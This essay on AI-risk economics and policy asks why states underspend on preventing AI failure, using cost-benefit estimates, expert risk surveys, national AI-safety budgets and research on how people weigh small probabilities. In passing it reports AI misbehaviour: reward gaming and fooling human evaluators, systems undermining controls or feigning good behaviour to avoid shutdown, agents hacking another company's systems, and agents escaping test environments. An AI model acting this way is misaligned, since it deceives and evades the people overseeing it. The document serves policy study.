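# Why national decision-makers underweight low-probability AI failure

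## What would a state lose if its own AI failed, and what is prevention worth to it?

Governments buy AI systems for their ministries and armed forces, help fund the research and computing power behind them, and regulate the companies that build them. They do so mostly in the hope of growth or military advantage. But a system that stopped doing what its makers wanted could badly hurt the country that built it, and a government can pay to make that less likely. How much it will pay depends on how much its decision-makers think the protection is worth, and they may undervalue it. Economists have standard ways to price a small chance of a huge loss, and psychologists and political scientists study why people and institutions depart from those prices.

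AI failure means an advanced AI system acting against its operators' intentions and causing serious harm. At the mild end, an AI agent might disable part of a power grid while pursuing a task its operators gave it. The most extreme case is permanent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines it more broadly as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. AI failure excludes misuse, such as a terrorist getting an obedient model to help design a virus, because the model has done what its user wanted. Surveys that quantify AI risk often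 combine the two.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its operators intend. It is hard because developers train modern systems with a scoring rule that rewards some outputs over others, instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. A system may find ways to score well that nobody intended. Shulman and Thornley collect several cases in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A robot hand used a camera trick to convince human evaluators that it was completing its task. Another system, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin.

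Faults like these matter little as long as developers can switch the system off or retrain it. A much more capable system might work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and behave well until developers could no longer stop it. Researchers have already seen AI systems undermine controls in some scenarios. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as evidence about individual capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, but does not say that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

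Several parts of government together decide what a state spends on alignment. The head of government sets priorities, ministries and agencies draft budgets and run projects, and the legislature approves the money and passes the laws. Where private firms build the most capable models, all of these decision-makers rely on the firms to tell them what the models can do and to carry out much of the safety work. Governments can still step in abruptly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the US government used an export-control directive on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

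To align its AI, a state not only spends money but also accepts delay and lost capability in exchange for a safer system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe safety as a tax on capability, since tests and staged releases reduce risk but slow progress.

Part of the benefit of prevention goes to the state that funds it. Roussel and colleagues call uncontrolled superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work) a "public cost", because it threatens the developer and its rival alike. A government that pays for alignment therefore protects foreigners too, and cannot charge them for it. It also protects its own citizens and its own hold on power, and those benefits would be worth paying for even if it cared about nobody else.

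### Pricing a small cut in risk

The private value of alignment is the expected loss that alignment spares the state that pays for it, leaving out benefits to other states. As a formula:

V = Δp × L

L is the state's own loss if the failure happens, and Δp is the reduction in the probability of failure, in percentage points, that the spending achieves. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability, so the reduction is worth L × Δp to the state. A programme that lowers a risk from 2% to 1.9% removes a twentieth of the risk, but Δp is 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand. If L is $500 billion, that reduction would be worth $500 million, and a government considering only its own interest should pay up to that amount.

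Officials act on the perceived private value, which is V distorted by their errors and personal incentives. They may misjudge how likely failure is or count only the part of L that they would bear themselves. A race with a rival state can also change the perceived value.

In a catastrophe most of L would be human lives, so the formula requires a dollar value for them, and government economists use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. It measures the value of small reductions in risk spread over many people, not the worth of a particular person. US agencies estimate it mainly from how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure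 for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley apply this tool to global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put together a package of measures for the US government to fund over ten years and suppose that it lowers the risk of such an event in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in the event is at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives in expectation. This figure is an average over very unequal outcomes, since the package averts no such catastrophe in 999 futures out of a thousand and saves more than 180 million Americans in the remaining one.

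At $7 million each, those 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefits come later than the costs, standard practice is to discount them by a fixed rate each year. Shulman and Thornley use 7%, the higher of the two rates that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, and assume that the government pays everything at the start and gains nothing until the tenth year. Ten years of discounting at 7% roughly halves the figure, to $646 billion. The package costs less than $400 billion, so it still passes the cost-benefit test.

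Most of the assumptions in that calculation make spending look less worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better guess for the reduction in risk. With that, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the result doesn't depend on concern for people not yet born. The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction used in the calculation, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit present evidence, and they find it plausible that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

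The $646 billion is the value of a package that covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so it does not measure the value of alignment alone. The package's listed costs come to $319.6 billion, nearly all of it for defence against disease, including a network to monitor rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion, and the 0.1-point cut in risk is for the whole package. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself by lowering the risk of catastrophe by about one chance in 65,000.

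The sum is a strictly private value because it counts only American deaths. A country with a tenth of America's population and the same dollar value per life would gain only about $65 billion from the same cut in risk, but the research needed to achieve it would cost just as much. Shulman and Thornley argue that a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but worth it for a group of countries that split the cost.

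### How much of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and asks what share of its income a selfish population should spend on safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to escape a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP, for a programme that removes the risk completely. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, mostly by limiting their own economic activity, though Jones adds that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

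The full model has a risk of extinction that strikes once, ten years from now. In the baseline the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best course then turns out to be spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The answer moves steeply with the risk:

- at 2%, the optimal share is 23.2%;
- at 0.5%, it is 8.3%;
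- at 0.1%, it is zero.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk varying between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending on prevention averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

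These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value for a life. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP comes to about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, but at $10 million a life, a reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The discrepancy appears to come from the units. The model measures spending in decades of income and the value of life in years of income, which makes a life look ten times too valuable relative to the spending that protects it. Under Jones's test, some spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by willingness to pay exceeds one. The baseline result is 3. With both quantities in the same units it is 0.3, and the best amount to spend against a 1% risk would be nothing.

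That result weakens the case for alignment less than it seems to, because it depends on how much safety a dollar buys. Jones assumes that spending a full year of American output, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a point, which makes prevention about thirty times cheaper, though most of that reduction comes from preventing disasters other than AI failure. Neither figure is based on measurement. Jones's simpler calculation holds under either assumption: a selfish population facing a 1% risk should be willing to give up several per cent of its income for some years to eliminate it, provided that the spending would actually do so.

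Both calculations also leave out the benefits a state postpones if it makes its AI safer by waiting. Jones assumes that AI will arrive and considers only money, and Shulman and Thornley also measure the cost of their package in dollars. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates, and by that reasoning a delay would also lose lives.

### How low is the probability?

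No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so estimates of its probability come from asking people. Their answers range from under 0.1% to more than 20%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the question defines a catastrophe and what deadline it sets. A finance ministry that refuses to choose an estimate is in effect assuming the probability is zero, though some critics doubt that such numbers mean anything.

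Some of the highest estimates come from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each AI risk in their field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes misuse.

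The experts' estimate for AI misalignment, the category closest to AI failure, fell from about 17% to 9% when they imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the danger. That 8-point drop is an estimate of Δp, which the other surveys did not include. For a $100 billion loss, it gives a V of $8 billion, but only if the whole loss falls on one state. Shulman and Thornley consider a far smaller cut in the risk of a far larger disaster, and that cut is worth eighty times as much.

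The panel's figures may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and each rated only risks within their own specialities, where people tend to worry most. They had no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

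The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 is closer to those lower figures for the worst outcomes. It asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
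| rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

The term "low-probability" fits only the largest AI failures, because the panel considers smaller disasters fairly likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 70%, and the public said 35%. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

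AI researchers have given higher numbers, but to a looser question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked them, without setting a deadline, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. These opinions are dated for such a fast-moving field. The survey was repeated in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still listed the new results as forthcoming.

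V depends on whether a government uses the median or the mean. A government that trusts every researcher equally should use the mean, which puts the risk at 16%, because an expected loss has to include the estimates of people who think disaster is likely. If it thinks the most worried respondents are badly calibrated, it will stay closer to the median of 5%.

Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and most gave loss of control as the most likely cause. This adds little evidence because, as Kauk points out, the models were probably trained on the published surveys. But the models' answers vary far less than the experts' do, which may matter if officials start asking chatbots for an estimate.

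Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different time horizons. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a decade, close to the forecasters' estimate for their rapid scenario. Plausible estimates for the coming decade therefore range from roughly 0.1%, for someone who expects slow progress, through 1%, to 10%, for someone who accepts the more worried researchers' estimates and thinks the danger is near.

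The table below shows what those three beliefs imply under Shulman and Thornley's method, assuming a programme removes one tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people. The cautious column uses a value of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, and the central column uses $11.8 million and 3%.

| Risk over the decade | Cut in risk | Value to the US, cautious | Value to the US, central |
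|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | $65 billion | $160 billion |
| 1% | 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 10% | 1 point | $6.5 trillion | $16 trillion |

These figures are too low in that they leave out economic ruin and a future in which people survive but no longer govern themselves. But they are too high for milder catastrophes, since preventing an event that killed a tenth of humanity would be worth less than a fifth as much.

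A $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be a bargain in every row. A programme that removed the same share but cost 1% of US GDP for ten years, about $3.1 trillion, would easily pay for itself if the risk is 10%. If the risk is 1%, it would not pay for itself on either set of prices, and would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to break even on the central ones. If the risk is 0.1%, it would not break even on the central prices even if it removed the risk entirely, so a government would not be mistaken to reject it.

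## Do governments give AI failure too little weight?

A government gives AI failure too little weight if it turns down protection that its own methods of cost-benefit analysis would justify. That protection could be research money, staff to test new models, legal powers over the companies that build them, or more of a minister's attention. A small safety budget doesn't prove that a government is making this mistake.

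For the United States, Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure of $646 billion for a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe gives a rough benchmark. At that price, a programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by at least this much:

| Cost of the programme | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 65 million |
| $20 million | 1 in 32 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 6.5 million |
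| $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 |

Official rules put a price on a life saved, but someone still has to estimate how much, if at all, testing AI models would reduce the risk of deaths. Some critics doubt that anyone can make that estimate.

### What governments have said and spent

At the first international summit on AI safety, in November 2023, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The four have acted on that warning in very different ways.

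The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body set up to test advanced models. The government's research plans to 2030 give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, enough to maintain its current work (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025). The £240 million for those four years is 0.4% of the research spending in the plan and one-sixth of the amount for the Met Office, the national weather service.

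A year later, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute another £120 million, increasing the original four-year sum by half. The same package includes £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. Most of that £295 million is for protection against hostile people using AI or other tools, which is misuse rather than AI failure. The institute's budget covers both misuse and AI failure.

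The American counterpart is much smaller. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the House members who draft spending bills, compares that with $55 million for all AI research and measurement at the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole.

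According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the US centre's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked its staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will soften the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more money.

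Some legislators think the centre needs far more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the committee unanimously approved a bill to put the centre into law, with $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. At the benchmark prices, the extra $80 million would be worth spending each year if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 8 million.

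A general shortage of federal money is an unlikely reason for the testing centre's size. In July 2026, federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up research. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counts 278 projects in it. The commitment is 500 times the testing centre's annual budget. The administration made it when total federal science funding was due to fall, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The ratio alone doesn't show that the government made an error, because a country could sensibly spend much more on using AI than on testing it.

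The centre's $10 million is also only part of the country's effort. Developers pay for most alignment work themselves, and intelligence and energy agencies have their own experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether to release them. An executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified testing process focused on cyberattacks, but developers can choose whether to take part.

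### The president's changing position

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, then waited more than 16 months before issuing a fuller order in June 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in September when he called for slower AI development and warned that within 6–12 months a swarm like that might be able to take over the internet.

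Trump answered on September 14 in a series of posts, quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), another Associated Press story. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he saw as a conspiracy against AI and data centres. Later that month he asked AI companies to commit to "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

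On October 4, Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). The White House also said he had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

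Over those two months, the president began to pay more attention to the danger, but he never accepted binding rules for developers, and the safety centre's budget didn't change.

### China and the European Union

Chinese leaders have not called the danger a hoax. National safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025 both address loss of control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Zheng Nanning, a scientist, briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. A year later, Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" in a speech to the conference. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a discussion among China specialists, treats this as his first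 known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but finds it unclear whether he meant a failure of alignment.

Chinese testing has begun to cover the risks that officials raise in speeches. In February 2026 a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception and loss of control to the benchmark it uses to test models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But regulators still spend most of their effort on what AI systems tell users, especially on politically sensitive content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that Chinese officials are unlikely to take up proposals built around loss of control, and that the country's leading developers mostly treat safety as compliance with rules.

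China's spending on AI safety is hard to determine. Its AI Safety and Development Association, the nearest equivalent to the British institute, is a coalition of existing organisations that represents China abroad and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its exact relationship to the state unclear. Beijing is also unwilling to delay its own AI for safety. In September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including one to the political regime itself, but China rejected American calls to slow down, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

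The European Union has relied on law. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice that names loss of control as a risk. The Commission may soon use these powers in a case of AI failure. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems.

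### Governments outside the race

African governments make a useful comparison because they build almost none of the most capable models and have no rival to beat. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements by ten governments and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies of thirteen countries. They graded how strongly each country stressed development and safety. They also separated near-term dangers, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, which include the concentration of power and advanced systems that pursue their own goals.

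All thirteen strategies put heavy emphasis on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's got a high grade for safety, and six got a low one. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the general mood when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." When governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant near-term dangers.

Leaders tended to say less about safety than their own officials had written. Of the nine countries with both speeches and a strategy in the collection, four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) got a lower grade for safety in their speeches than in their strategy, and only South Africa got a higher one. Two people graded a small collection that left out some documents because of their language, so a difference of one grade means little. Ethiopia's drop from medium-high to low is stronger evidence of a real difference.

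Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in the explanation that governments short of money for clinics and electricity have more urgent things to do than prevent AI failure. They consider it incomplete because disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs already affect Africans, and because technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as priorities. They also point out that structural dangers, unlike biased algorithms, have no victims who can complain and no regulator who can act.

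Their objection is stronger for disinformation than for AI failure. A catastrophe would harm Zambia as much per head as it would America, so L, the loss, is large. But Zambia doesn't train the most capable models or regulate the firms that do, so Δp, the amount by which it could reduce the risk, is close to zero. Its government therefore loses very little by ignoring the danger. It could still press for safeguards in international forums, although only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

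### Why a government might do little

Officials who do little about AI failure may think it is very unlikely, may think the same money and effort would do more good elsewhere, or may accept that the danger is real and still not act in proportion to it. Only the last group gives the risk too little weight. Officials who think the risk is tiny may be wrong, but their budgets are consistent with that belief.

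Trump mixed these reasons in his posts of September 14. "Hoax" implies a probability near zero, and the remark about China implies that winning the race matters more. His claim that a strong president is guardrail enough suggests he thinks someone is already dealing with the danger. He also took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which would make little sense if there was nothing to fear. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a leader believes. Share prices slipped that morning because investors thought companies might build AI more slowly, so Trump had good reason to sound confident whatever he thought.

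Chinese policymakers appear to give AI failure little weight mainly because they consider it unlikely. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes them as mostly regarding AI as powerful but governable. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-linked think tank accepted that highly capable AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. If the think tank ranked dangers by likelihood alone, it weighted them wrongly, because it ignored the size of the loss.

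None of these reasons fully explains Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. He accepted the danger and wanted to spend more on reducing it, but couldn't say what the money would achieve. A budget committee that asks for a justified figure will tend to give little to a programme whose benefits nobody can measure, even if every member is worried.

Public disagreement about AI is also more about probabilities than values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker to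 find the claims on which the two actually differed.

Those claims were mostly forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and were rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic computer scientist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered much more in the debate over AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. Podcast guests don't set national budgets, and they may not give all their reasons in an interview. Still, someone who dismisses AI failure is more likely to doubt it will happen than to be indifferent to it.

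### The case against acting on the estimates

If the disagreement is about probabilities, a government might try to settle it by consulting forecasters, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think would be a mistake. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would take something valuable from many people and companies. If the reason for the ban is a probability of extinction, somebody has to be able to explain where that probability came from.

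Insurers can explain their probability estimates because they have records of thousands of similar drivers. Forecasters have no such records for extinction caused by AI. They have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because they can extrapolate from many small impacts and calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a theory of technological progress and politics that would allow a similar calculation for AI.

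Estimates of the risk rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

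A government could normally choose between forecasters by their records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even then it barely worsens the forecaster's score.

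The logarithmic rule scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier rule uses the squared error. If the lowest answer is ε, the average loss of score is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so detecting this loss takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier rule. For ε = 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule and a trillion with the Brier rule.

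Those numbers depend on the mix of questions. Someone who gave a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events whose true probability was one in a million would expect about five to happen and would almost certainly see none. A test made up entirely of rare events would therefore expose the exaggeration quickly. But a forecaster who did well on rare floods or bank failures might still be bad at judging AI.

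Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe the technology will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are drawn to forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has reason to report the higher end. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there may be biases in the other direction, but they set these aside because they think whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to make the case.

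Finally, they warn that multiplying a guess by billions of lives can justify almost anything. The break-even table has this weakness. If $10 million is well spent whenever it lowers the risk by one in 65 million, nearly every project with a plausible story passes, and the test can't help an official choose among them.

Other critics object to who is giving the warnings. When Amodei proposed new laws for AI developers in November 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that leading firms wanted rules that would serve their own interests. Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint in September, that the rules these executives wanted would bankrupt them. A firm's motives are a good reason to check its warnings with people who have no stake in the industry, and to look hard at who would gain from a particular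 rule, but they don't make the danger any smaller. A public testing centre would also leave the government less dependent on the firms' word.

Critics have also long complained that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and displacing workers. This would be a serious problem if governments had neglected those harms to prepare for loss of control. But the African strategies and Chinese regulation deal mainly with present harms and contain little on advanced systems that escape control. In Washington, a $10 million centre is too small to have diverted much from present harms.

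### What follows if nobody knows the probability?

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability, because every policy implies one. For example, turning down a $10 billion programme that would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth makes sense, on the cautious prices, only if the risk over the decade is below about 0.015%, or one in 6,500. Most of the forecasts are higher.

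The reply assumes that officials know what the programme would do. They might instead accept a risk of 1% but doubt that the money would reduce it. One reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a policy needs an estimate of what it would change, but that there is no clear picture of AI development without safety work, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. So a rejected budget limits what officials can consistently believe about Δp, the reduction in risk, but not what they can believe about the risk itself.

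Another reader pointed out that, because the risk from AI is uncertain, it could turn out to be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a confident prediction about something they consider unpredictable. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. By the same reasoning, the reader argued, a government should check that its policies would still look sensible if the risk were high.

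Their argument is strongest against expensive or coercive measures that depend on a particular estimate, such as halting development or spending 1% of GDP a year because the risk is said to be 10%. It is much weaker for smaller failures, because forecasters can count incidents like the attack on Hugging Face and learn within a few years whether their predictions were right. It also doesn't justify leaving a testing centre with no permanent head and a budget that the sponsor of the centre's bill wants to multiply by ten. Better testing doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and it would help to prevent cyberattacks even if the chance of extinction were zero.

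## Do people give small probabilities too much weight or too little?

People give small probabilities too much weight in some cases and too little in others. Some refuse to fly after a plane crash, while others build on a flood plain and turn down cheap insurance. Officials could therefore make either mistake about a small risk of AI failure. Psychology gives some guidance on which to expect, because people treat a danger they have read about differently from one they have lived with, and fear also affects how they weigh it.

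### When people read the odds

When a danger arouses strong emotion, people react to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is, as the legal scholar Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002). This can make them worry far too much about a remote danger or treat a real one as if it didn't exist.

Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to get out of an imaginary study that carried some chance of a bad outcome. For some people this was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the median amounts were $7 and $10, so making it 99 times as likely raised the amount by less than half.

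Fear may not be the whole explanation. People can work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, but they can't do the same calculation for a shock, so they may have named a price for shocks in general. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, later asked Harvard law students how much they would want to be paid to accept a shock after class. The median answer was $50, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. The two groups had only 12 and 23 students.

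Sunstein also ran an experiment based on a decision that the US Environmental Protection Agency had faced, over arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students in Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk. Each student saw one size of risk, either one in a million or one in 100,000. Some read only that the disease was cancer, and others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the test with 67 students at Harvard. These were the average answers:

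| Risk removed | Chicago, plain | Chicago, vivid | Harvard, plain | Harvard, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 | $59 | $212 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 | $241 | $250 |

Removing a risk ten times as large should be worth about ten times as much. Students would pay roughly three or four times as much when the risk was described plainly, and less than twice as much when it was described vividly. The difference between the two descriptions could have been due to chance in Chicago. It was statistically significant at Harvard, but each group had 20 students or fewer. The answer sheet also stopped at "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not offer $1,000 to remove the larger one.

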